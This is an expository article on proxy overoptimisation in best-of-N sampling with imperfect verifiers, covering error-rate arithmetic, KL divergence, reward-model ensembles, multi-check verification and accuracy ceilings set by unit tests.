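# Proxy overoptimisation in best-of-N selection with imperfect verifiers

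## How best-of-N selection works and how it can lower quality

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model is given the same task N times, its random sampling produces different outputs, and a verifier picks the one the user sees. The method is also called rejection sampling or reranking. It is simple and often competitive with more complex techniques. In a post on the mathematics of the method, OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a model that browsed the web to answer questions, taking the best of 64 outputs beat a version trained with reinforcement learning.

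An output's true quality is how well it meets the user's need, such as for a correct answer or a program that works on every input. Measuring this directly is usually slow or expensive, so the verifier uses a proxy, such as whether a program passes a handful of tests or how an answer scores with a reward model, which is a model trained to predict the outputs people prefer. Selection depends on the proxy alone. When N is small, outputs that score well on the proxy tend to be good. A larger N also turns up outputs that score well for other reasons, and true quality can then fall while the proxy score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

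### Two forms of selection

In every version of best-of-N selection, a language model called the generator writes N candidate outputs for one task, each independently of the others. The verifier then examines them.

In the accept-or-reject form, the verifier accepts or rejects each output separately. The system submits one of the accepted outputs, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses a system that picks at random among the accepted outputs. Many systems instead stop at the first accepted output, which gives the same chance of success for the same maximum N because the order of the draws is unrelated to quality. The standard verifier for this form is a set of unit tests, small programs that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

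In the highest-score form, each output gets a score and the system submits the highest-scoring one. The score can come from a reward model, or from a language model judge that returns a grade or a probability. There is no minimum score, so the system always submits something. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reserve the word "verification" for the accept-or-reject form and call the highest-score form "ranking", though they concede that the boundary can be unclear.

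Stroebl and colleagues also give an example of a wrong output that passes. One task in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's function wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the benchmark's tests contained only whole numbers. It failed on HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to the benchmark and which researchers use as a stand-in for true quality.

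### Coverage, error rates and precision

Coverage is the probability that at least one of the N outputs is correct. If each output is correct with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a generator that is right 20% of the time reaches 89% coverage with ten tries. This formula assumes that every task is equally hard, but real tasks vary in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average, which would imply 96% coverage with ten tries. Applying the formula to each problem's own solve rate and averaging the results gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

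Coverage limits what selection can achieve, and actual selection may fall far short of it. On the same MATH problems, submitting the most common answer stays near 43% accuracy while coverage climbs to 98%. The rest of the story is about the verifier, and three numbers describe one that accepts or rejects:

- The true-accept rate, t, is the probability that it accepts a correct output.
- The false-accept rate, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong output.
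- Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, which works out as pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Precision depends on the generator as well as the verifier, so the false-accept rate and the share of wrong answers among accepted outputs can move in opposite directions. For example, a weak generator might be right 20% of the time and be paired with a verifier that has a true-accept rate of 0.9 and a false-accept rate of 0.1. Of 1,000 outputs, the verifier accepts 180 of the 200 right ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so 31% of accepted outputs are wrong. A strong generator might be right 80% of the time but make mistakes that are harder to spot, raising the false-accept rate to 0.3. With the same true-accept rate, the verifier accepts 720 of the 800 right outputs and 60 of the 200 wrong ones, so only 8% of accepted outputs are wrong.

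The same formula can be written in terms of odds, and *Odds Law* (2026) uses this form as its central tool. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by t/f. For the weak generator, t/f is 9, so odds of 1:4 become 9:4. For the strong generator, t/f is only 3, but the odds start at 4:1 and rise to 12:1.

Papers on the subject do not distinguish these quantities, which makes the papers easy to misread. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models have a larger share of wrong programs among those that pass. Using HumanEval+ as the ground truth, Iyengar found that the false-accept rate rises with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both papers use the term "false positive rate", and Iyengar presents the second finding as a replication of the first. The findings are compatible, but the papers measure different quantities.

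### Measuring how hard selection pushes

N itself is an awkward measure of selection pressure, since going from 1 to 10 changes the submitted output far more than going from 1,000 to 1,010. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs after selection and the outputs of the generator alone. For each output that selection might submit, take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, then average over the submitted outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the highest-score form the standard expression is

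KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The expression above follows from a short argument about ranks. Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score below a given output. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, its density is N·u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1. The logarithm of that density is log N + (N − 1) log u. The average of log u over the best-of-N draws is −1/N, so the average log density is log N − (N − 1)/N. This is about 3.2 nats at N = 64 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. Beyond small N, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats, and according to the OpenAI post, reaching 10 nats takes an N of around 60,000.

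The expression is exact when scores never tie and no single output has a noticeable probability. Many papers used it without stating these conditions. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the expression is only an upper bound for a model with a finite set of possible outputs, and Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to a wider class of models. The bound is close to the true divergence when the generator is unlikely to produce the same output twice in N draws. Long free-form answers usually meet this condition, but short ones may not. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model gives one of two outputs with equal probability, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is.

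In the accept-or-reject form, which takes the first output that falls in some accepted set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that a single draw is accepted, according to the OpenAI post. For the weak generator above, which has 26% of its outputs accepted, that is 1.3 nats. This divergence does not depend on N, so more draws make it more likely that something passes but do not push the submitted output any further towards the extreme.

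### The first measurements

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) gave an early report of a decline in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, though most of their results favoured verifiers. They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems, and used it to compare fine-tuning with highest-score selection. They drew 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict the label. At test time, the second model ranked 100 new solutions to each problem. With 6-billion-parameter models, choosing the top-ranked solution did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

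Cobbe and colleagues then varied the number of solutions per problem, and accuracy rose up to 400 solutions before beginning to fall. They suggested that the larger search was finding adversarial solutions that fooled the verifier, but they did not test this separately. They settled on 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit. Accuracy improved further when they took a vote among the top-ranked solutions. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, or about the top 30 of 3,200.

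Unlike GSM8K, a task such as writing a helpful reply has no answer key, and paying people to judge enough replies to trace a whole curve is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as true quality. They used the gold model to label which output scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then selected outputs with a proxy model and scored the selected outputs with the gold model.

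The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that best-of-N selection fits the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in gold score over a single draw, and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The α term captures the early gain and the β term the later loss. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β, and the whole gain has gone at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. Because divergence grows so slowly with N, that can be a long way off. If a curve peaked at N = 64, selection would not become worse than a single draw until N was near 900,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form on data up to N = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment out to 60,000, so the fit at large N was a real prediction.

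Larger proxy models raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β shrank as the proxy grew. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

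Gao and colleagues also considered why the gold score eventually falls as selection gets stronger. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the noise would make selection less effective, but the gold score would keep rising. They attribute most of the fall to selection reaching outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

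The paper acknowledges that because the gold model is a neural network, the experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model's labels, but not any gap between those labels and what people want.

### Three outcomes as N grows

As N grows, true quality can keep rising, level off, or fall. Overoptimisation occurs only when true quality falls while the proxy keeps rising. In the accept-or-reject form, with a single task and fixed error rates, success levels off at the verifier's precision. In the highest-score form, the result depends on whether correct or wrong outputs dominate the upper tail of the score distribution. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) lists four main patterns for this form: a steady rise, a dip and then a rise, a rise and then a fall, and a steady fall.

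The effect of increasing N can depend on whether the verifier ranks outputs or only accepts and rejects them. Suppose that half of a generator's outputs are correct, and that 1% are wrong but overrated, meaning that the verifier scores them above everything else. It ranks all other wrong outputs below the correct ones. Choosing the highest score then succeeds if the N draws include a correct output and no overrated ones. The success rate is 50% at N = 1, peaks at about 93% at N = 6, and falls to 37% at N = 100 and nearly zero at N = 1,000, while the proxy score of the submitted output keeps rising. If the same verifier instead accepts the correct and overrated outputs without ranking them, and rejects the rest, the success rate rises to 98% and stays there.

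### Widening the proxy

The natural remedy for a faulty verifier is to add checks, where a check is one component that gives a verdict or a score. What this involves differs considerably from paper to paper.

The cheapest way to add checks is to repeat one, for example by asking the same language-model judge several times and counting the answers. This reduces the effect of random variation in the judge's replies, but it doesn't fix a blind spot, a class of wrong outputs that the judge nearly always accepts. Another option is to use different checks of the same property. Iyengar uses eight different language-model judges that all assess correctness. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same preference data from different random starting points. A developer has to measure how different such checks really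 are. Lastly, a developer can add checks of new properties, so that the proxy covers more of what the user wants. *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) describes a system in which each verifier approves or rejects one aspect of an output.

The rule for combining the checks matters as much as their number. The table assumes three checks with independent errors, each with a true-accept rate of 0.9 and a false-accept rate of 0.1. The last column is for the generator that is right 20% of the time.

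| Rule | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Wrong share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check only | 90% | 10% | 31% |
| All three must accept | 73% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Majority of three | 97% | 2.8% | 10% |
| Any one accepts | 99.9% | 27% | 52% |

Requiring every check to accept is the strictest rule. If each of k independent checks accepts a correct output with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, all k accept with probabilities t^k and f^k, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out. Adding checks therefore reduces false acceptances quickly but also rejects more good outputs. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses the same rule as a series of gates. A majority vote improves both error rates when the checks are independent and each is right more often than not. Accepting an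 output when any one check approves it raises the false-accept rate, which goes from 1/4 to 37/64 after three calls in a worked example in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026). These results depend heavily on independence. If the second and third checks always repeat the first one's verdict, every row of the table has the same values as the top row.

Scores need other rules, the simplest of which is averaging. Multi-Agent Verification uses it even for yes-or-no verdicts, ranking outputs by the share of checks that approve. Coste and colleagues point out that, with averaging, one badly mistaken check can make an output rank first. For example, an output with scores of 10, 2 and 2 has a higher average than one with 4, 4 and 4. Taking the minimum reverses that order and protects the result as long as at least one check does not overrate the output, but it can also reduce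 performance. Coste and colleagues also tried a compromise that subtracts a penalty from the average when the checks disagree.

### Three positions

Researchers disagree about what a developer should do. One option is to add checks, since, according to *Odds Law*, each check with independent errors multiplies the odds that an accepted output is correct. Stroebl and colleagues argue that developers should accept that a verifier's false acceptances cap accuracy, however many samples they draw. A third option is to limit selection by stopping near the N at which true quality peaks. *Whether or Where?* (2026) gives conditions under which there is only one such peak.

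## The case for more samples and more checks

Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the N samples, never falls as N grows. More checks can help because a system that draws enough samples often already has a correct answer and only has to recognise it. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, call the distance between coverage and actual success the "generation-verification gap". They drew 100 answers per question from the open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The first answer was right 68.4% of the time, and at least one of the 100 was right 91.9% of the time. Choosing the most common answer raised accuracy only to 72.2%, so better selection could recover up to about 20 of the 28 percentage points that voting missed.

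Better selection looks feasible because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026), a design for a system that combines models with checks, gives the examples of running tests, recomputing a sum and searching for a counterexample. When only a language model can judge the output, Aksu recommends asking the judge to find a concrete flaw instead of rating quality, and using several different judges so that one judge's blind spot does not decide the outcome.

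### How independent checks multiply evidence

The mathematics comes from Aksu's companion report, *Odds Law*. One acceptance multiplies the starting odds, p/(1 − p), by t/f, because correct outputs pass with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The accepted output then goes to a second check. If the second check's errors are independent of the first's, its error rates on the surviving outputs are the same as on fresh ones. The same step therefore applies again, with the new odds as the starting point. After k checks have all accepted,

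odds = p/(1 − p) × (t₁/f₁) × (t₂/f₂) × … × (t_k/f_k).

Suppose that half of 1,000 outputs are correct, and that each check accepts every correct output and 30% of the wrong ones that reach it. The first check accepts all 500 correct outputs and 150 wrong ones, so 76.9% of the accepted outputs are correct. The second leaves 45 wrong outputs, which raises the figure to 91.7%. After five checks, only about one wrong output remains, and 99.8% of the accepted outputs are correct. The number of wrong outputs therefore falls exponentially with the number of checks.

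Checking therefore takes far fewer calls than voting. In an example from *Odds Law*, a generator is right 55% of the time, and each check accepts 80% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones. Five checks raise the share of correct outputs to 99.9%, using a few dozen calls to models and checks. A majority vote would need about 1,400 samples to reach the same target.

The same example shows why proponents want more samples as well as more checks. Only 33% of correct outputs pass all five checks, so the system has to draw five or six outputs on average to get one that passes.

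In principle, any check that accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones adds evidence. But requiring every check to accept is a poor way to use weak checks. If each has a true-accept rate t of 0.6 and a false-accept rate f of 0.5, raising the probability that an output is correct from 50% to 99.9% would take 38 checks, and only about four correct outputs in a billion would pass them all. A better rule also counts rejections as evidence. Each one multiplies the odds that the output is correct by (1 − t)/(1 − f), which is 0.8 here, and the system submits the output with the highest final odds.

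All of this assumes that the checks make independent errors. That is, a wrong output that passes one check must be no more likely than other wrong outputs to pass another, and the same must hold for correct outputs. Checks that tend to miss the same errors improve accuracy less than the formula predicts. In a simulation of the Maestro Order design, Aksu raised accuracy from 55% to 98% with two checks and to 99.9% with four. But the simulated checks satisfy the formula's assumptions, so the result confirms the arithmetic without showing how real checks behave.

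### Ensembles of reward models

Coste and colleagues ran an early test of the idea on real reward models in 2023. They followed Gao and colleagues' gold-model design but used open models. The generator had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. Human annotators often disagree about which output is better, so Coste and colleagues also trained proxies on data with 25% of the comparisons deliberately mislabelled. They selected from up to 12,500 outputs, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats.

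They compared averaging the five proxies with the two more cautious rules. Worst-case optimisation takes the minimum score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation penalises disagreement by subtracting a constant, λ, times the variance of the scores from their average. With λ at 0.5, the value that worked best for best-of-N selection, the output with scores of 10, 2 and 2 drops from an average of 4.7 to −2.4, well below the one with three scores of 4.

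Neither cautious rule showed any overoptimisation up to N = 12,500, with or without label noise, but averaging overoptimised when the labels were noisy. Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious selection "practically eliminates overoptimization" and improves performance by up to 70%. In their detailed results, the largest gains were about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These figures compare final gold scores at the largest N with the average for single reward models, so they include any decline in the single models' scores after their peak. Larger proxies benefited too, but using more than four or five models added little.

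Later papers make a weaker claim for ensembles. *Odds Law* would predict continuing gains only if the members' errors were independent, which is unlikely for reward models trained on the same data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews the earlier experiments and concludes that cautious rules can greatly reduce overoptimisation, especially with noisy labels, but cannot eliminate it because all members share some failures. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also calls ensembles a partial remedy, and adds that the cost of several reward models makes the approach impractical for many developers.

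A more recent best-of-N test also shows that using more reward models is not enough by itself. Saad-Falcon and colleagues averaged the scores of the ten top-ranked models on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, to choose among 100 answers. Accuracy was 69.1%, barely better than taking the first answer and worse than the 72.7% from the top-ranked reward model alone. They did not test Coste and colleagues' cautious rules in this comparison, so the result is evidence only against plain averaging.

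### Why a larger pool can be easier to check

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, found that more samples made the verifier's job easier, even though each wrong output is another chance for it to be fooled. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both generated and verified the solutions. As verifier, it rewrote each solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, searched it for errors, and judged the final answer. It did this many times per solution, and the share of favourable verdicts became the solution's score. When the top solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs.

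The table gives the number of problems solved. AIME is a mathematics competition, and the two LiveBench sets test mathematics and reasoning.

| Benchmark | One answer | Most common of 200 | Best-verified of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 problems) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

With more samples, voting converges on the generator's most probable answer, even if it is wrong, but a good verifier can pick out a correct answer that appears only once. On one AIME problem, 124 of 200 solutions gave the wrong answer, 1, and a single solution gave the correct answer, 601. The verifier scored that solution at 98% and every solution with the answer 1 at 36% or less.

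Zhao and colleagues then separated the effect of coverage from that of verification. For each N, they looked only at questions for which at least one of the N solutions reached the correct answer, and they left out questions that voting over 200 solutions already got right. With the number of verdicts per solution fixed at 50, the verifier's accuracy on the remaining questions still rose as N grew. They call this "implicit scaling" and attribute it to the quality of the solutions. The verifier may reject a solution that reaches the right answer with a gap in its reasoning. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also rigorous, which earns a very high score, so correct solutions come to dominate the highest scores as N grows.

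A larger pool also gives the verifier more solutions to compare. Language models often overlook an error in a long solution but can recognise it once they know where to look, and errors are often found where two solutions diverge. Pairwise comparisons raised the number of MATH problems that verification solved from 457, slightly fewer than voting solved, to 467.

These results are favourable but took a lot of compute. The scaling experiments used 50 verdicts on each of 200 solutions, or 10,000 verdicts per question. The scores in the table come from single runs, and the AIME set has only 15 problems. Zhao and colleagues also found that leading models of the time were poor at verification without careful prompting, so the gains depend on how the developer sets up the check as well as how often it runs.

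### Adding different checks

Zhao and colleagues mostly repeated one kind of check. *Multi-Agent Verification* tests whether adding different kinds helps. The researchers built 20 checks from two inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The checks varied in which model they used, what they looked for (such as mathematical correctness or unit errors), and their method (such as working step by step or trying edge cases). For each subject, they used a validation set to choose the checks that worked best together.

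With 16 candidates per question, accuracy usually rose as the number of checks increased, by up to 10 percentage points for large generators and 20 for small ones. The gains tended to shrink as more checks were added, and in some cases accuracy fell before it rose. Gemini 1.5 Flash gets 52.7% on MATH with one answer. With up to 256 candidates, voting and a single reward model both levelled off at around 61%, while the combined checks kept improving and reached 69%. On a small budget the combined checks did worse, because running several checks left less of the budget for candidates.

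The variety of checks seemed to matter as well as their number. In seven of eight comparisons, a set of different checks beat the same number of calls to the best single check, but often by tiny margins. On one benchmark, the scores were 66.7% and 66.3% of 300 questions, a difference of one question. In the eighth comparison, repeating the best check won by six points. Combining different checks did not always beat simpler methods either. With GPT-4o generating answers to MATH problems, a single reward model reached 80.7% and the combined checks reached 76.3%.

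One likely weakness is that the method gives every check an equal vote. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' comparison on Llama's answers, it averaged 71.6%, slightly below simple voting among the answers. Their own system, Weaver, combines 33 reward models and language-model judges, none larger than 72 billion parameters, and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. Weaver reached 87.7% on the same answers, closing more than four-fifths of the gap between first-answer accuracy (68.4%) and coverage (91.9%).

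Weaver turns each score into an acceptance or a rejection, discards the least reliable checks, and combines the rest by the rule that *Odds Law* implies: each verdict shifts the odds by an amount that depends on that check's error rates. Measuring 33 sets of error rates would normally take many labelled answers. Weaver estimates them from how often the checks agree. If two checks have independent errors, then

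share that both accept = p·t₁·t₂ + (1 − p)·f₁·f₂,

share that the first accepts = p·t₁ + (1 − p)·f₁.

A developer can observe the left-hand side of each equation without knowing which answers are correct. Given a value for p, many pairs of checks provide enough equations to estimate every error rate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimated p from labels on 1% of the questions.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that Weaver's accuracy kept improving as they raised N to 1,024, after other methods had levelled off. In a separate experiment, they added up to 15 checks one at a time, starting with the most accurate. The combination beat the best single check by up to 8.5 percentage points, but each new check added less than the one before. They attribute this to biases that the checks share on hard questions, so the equations' assumption of independence holds only approximately. Weaver is still the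 best evidence for this position, because it shows that checks too weak to be much use alone can recover most of the available coverage when weighted well.

### Finding errors and confirming them

Extra checking effort can also go into making each check better. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) consider a setting where correct solutions are rare and experts have time to read only a few candidates. They want a verifier that rejects as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting almost no correct ones, which means keeping the true-accept rate near 1 and pushing the false-accept rate down.

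OSVerify divides the work of checking a solution between two roles. A proposer searches for possible errors in the whole solution, then in each half, then in each quarter. A validator takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. It judges each error 16 times, and the system rejects the solution if a large enough share of the validator's judgements confirm any one error. Splitting the roles this way assumes that confirming a named error is a much narrower task than searching for one. On research-level problems, the same model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged named errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of good from bad.

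Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a vote among 16 judgements of the whole solution. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model, as the verifier and set each method to reject at most 5% of correct solutions. On problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, voting accepted 61.6% of wrong solutions and OSVerify accepted 29.6%. Extra training for the validator cut OSVerify's figure to 10.4%. If each method accepts 95% of correct solutions, acceptance by voting multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by about 1.5, and acceptance by the trained system multiplies them by about 9. The improvement was smaller on FirstProof-Eval, a set of research-level problems, where voting accepted 64.1% of wrong solutions, OSVerify accepted 42.0%, and OSVerify with the trained validator accepted 37.7%.

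Judging the whole solution more times soon stopped helping, because the extra judgements gave a more precise estimate of the judge's opinion without improving that opinion. OSVerify did better at every budget that Nie and colleagues tried on FirstProof-Eval. It also levelled off, and most of the gain from dividing the solution had appeared by the time it was split into quarters. Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds on the same problems they used for the results, so a developer setting a threshold in advance should expect somewhat worse results. They also applied OSVerify, using stronger models, to 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11 that human experts confirmed, though the main conclusions held after corrections.

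### What the position predicts

The strongest version of this position holds that overoptimisation comes from weighing evidence badly and that a good enough verifier would prevent it. Suppose a verifier's scores are accurate probabilities, so that 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 are correct. The submitted output is then correct as often as its score implies. Drawing more candidates can only raise the highest score, so true quality rises with the proxy. Adding a check cannot lower expected quality either, because a verifier that weighs evidence correctly gives no weight to a check that adds no information. Aksu makes both conditions design rules in *Maestro Order*. Confidence must match the true odds of correctness, and additional work must never reduce the system's information about an output.

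If this position is right, adding checks should keep raising true quality at every N above 1. On a plot of true quality against N, the curve for a verifier with ten checks should be higher than the curve for one with five, and closer to coverage, and neither should fall as N grows. It would count against the position if the curve still peaked and fell after a developer added well-weighted checks, or if it levelled off well below coverage however many checks the developer added.

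## The case that an imperfect verifier sets a ceiling

The case for more checks assumes that the developer can keep improving the verifier, but often the verifier is fixed, for instance because a project has only the unit tests its programmers wrote. The developer can then only draw more outputs. Stroebl and colleagues argue that, in this situation, accuracy stays below 100% however much compute the developer uses, unless the verifier rejects every wrong output. Each draw gives the generator another chance to produce a correct output, but a wrong output is as likely to pass on the hundredth draw as on the first.

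### The success formula

Iyengar gives an exact formula for the accept-or-reject form. Take a single task on which each output is correct with probability p, and a verifier with true-accept rate t and false-accept rate f. Two quantities describe what happens on each draw:

- a = pt is the probability that the output is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- s = pt + (1 − p)f is the probability that the verifier accepts it, correct or not.

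Suppose the system submits the first output that passes. It succeeds on the first draw with probability a. It succeeds on the second if the verifier rejects the first output, which has probability 1 − s, and the second is correct and passes, which has probability a. The third draw adds a(1 − s)², and so on. Adding up N of these terms gives

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the probability that at least one of the N outputs passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor, a/s, is the verifier's precision on this task, and N does not appear in it. Every extra draw adds a positive amount, so success on a single task never falls, but the amounts shrink and the total levels off at a/s. (Highest-score selection has no such guarantee and can get worse as N grows.)

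The formula assumes that the draws are independent and the error rates stay fixed. Iyengar notes that it ignores near-duplicate outputs, which may matter at large N.

If a verifier makes no false acceptances, f is zero, a equals s and the ceiling is 100%, so false rejections only make the system slower to reach it. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal mathematical proof only if every step is valid. Unit tests and language-model judges can accept wrong answers.

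### One check and two

If a generator is right 30% of the time and a check accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, then 27% of outputs are both correct and accepted (a = 0.27) and 34% are accepted overall (s = 0.34). The ceiling is 0.27/0.34, or 79.4%. Adding a second required check with the same error rates and independent errors raises the ceiling to 97.2%, because 81% of correct outputs pass both checks but only 1% of wrong ones do (a = 0.243, s = 0.25).

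| N | Coverage | One check: right answer | One check: wrong answer | Two checks: right answer | Two checks: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 24.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 56.6% | 14.7% | 56.2% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 64.3% | 16.7% | 66.4% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 78.2% | 20.3% | 91.7% | 2.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 79.4% | 20.6% | 97.2% | 2.8% |

If none of the N draws passes, the system submits nothing. With one check, this happens 66% of the time at N = 1 and less than 2% of the time at N = 10. The system therefore answers more often as N increases, but about one in five of its answers is wrong at every N.

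The second check makes results slightly worse up to N = 3, because it rejects some correct outputs and the system has few others to choose from. It helps from N = 4, and at N = 10 it adds more than 13 percentage points. With a single check, going from ten draws to a million would add barely one point.

How soon the ceiling matters depends on the false-accept rate, f. Iyengar shows that an imperfect verifier lowers the success rate by at most N × f compared with one that has the same true-accept rate but never accepts a wrong output. If f is 0.1%, the loss at N = 10 is at most one percentage point, so a developer who never draws more than ten outputs could treat the verifier as perfect.

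Real checks can be much weaker than the one in the example. Iyengar uses published verdicts from eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and finds that a randomly chosen judge accepts 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. With those rates and a generator that is right 30% of the time, the ceiling would be only 44%.

### Why weaker models could not catch a stronger one

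In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues tested whether repeated sampling could let a cheap model match an expensive one, as many had hoped. They used HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, with the original tests as the verifier and the larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the ground truth. The generators ranged from early code models to GPT-4o, then a leading model. Each model supplied at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Command Light, a weak model that often produced nothing that passed, supplied 1,000 per task on HumanEval.

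Under the formula, accuracy on a task with no limit on N equals the share of passing programs that are correct, which Stroebl and colleagues could estimate from the samples they had. They compared each weaker model's ceiling with GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. If 79% of a weak model's passing programs are correct and a strong model is right 85% of the time on the first try, resampling can never bring the weak model up to the strong model's accuracy. Several models had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy on both benchmarks.

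A model's ceiling rose almost linearly with its single-attempt accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the problems less well and so write fragile programs that happen to pass a few tests. They examined ten of the wrong programs that passed and found logic errors, failures on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and code too slow for large inputs. Wrong programs that passed were also harder to read than correct ones, with more violations of the prompt's rules on naming, commenting and line length.

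Poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct, and the gap between weak and strong models was even wider on these tasks. If Stroebl and colleagues had used the original tests both as the verifier and to judge correctness, every program that passed would have counted as correct and the ceiling would not have appeared in the results.

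The experiment covers only short programming tasks with tests written by people. Stroebl and colleagues left out tasks where a program passed the larger suite but failed the original tests, so their verifier never rejects a correct program, though real tests sometimes do. They also did not examine whether the models had seen the benchmarks in training. The models are now old, so the result does not show that today's cheap models fall short of today's expensive ones. A developer can still check the condition for any pair of models by comparing the weaker model's precision with the stronger model's single-attempt accuracy.

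### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. In practice a wrong answer is often worse, because people may use a program with a hidden bug. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct submission a reward of 1, no submission a reward of 0, and each wrong submission a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. For every N up to 200, they averaged the reward over 1,000 random orderings of each model's HumanEval programs.

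More attempts never reduced the reward when there was no cost, but with a cost, the reward typically rose for a few attempts and then fell, even though computation was free. At a cost of 4, the best N was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. At high enough costs, the best N was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model.

The formula for a single task cannot produce this peak, which appears only when tasks differ in difficulty. In the one-check example, each draw the system makes adds 0.27 to the expected benefit and 0.07 times the penalty for a wrong answer to the expected loss. Every further draw is therefore worthwhile if the penalty is below about 3.9, and none is if it is above that.

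A simple probability model in Stroebl and colleagues' appendix, with numbers from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, shows how this works. Llama is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the set, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Most easy tasks produce a passing program on the first attempt, so the tasks that need a second are mostly hard. The first program to pass is correct 84% of the time if it comes on the first attempt, 58% if it comes on the second, and 42% if it comes on the third. The best number of attempts is therefore three if the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.7, two if it is 1, one if it is 2, and zero if it is 10.

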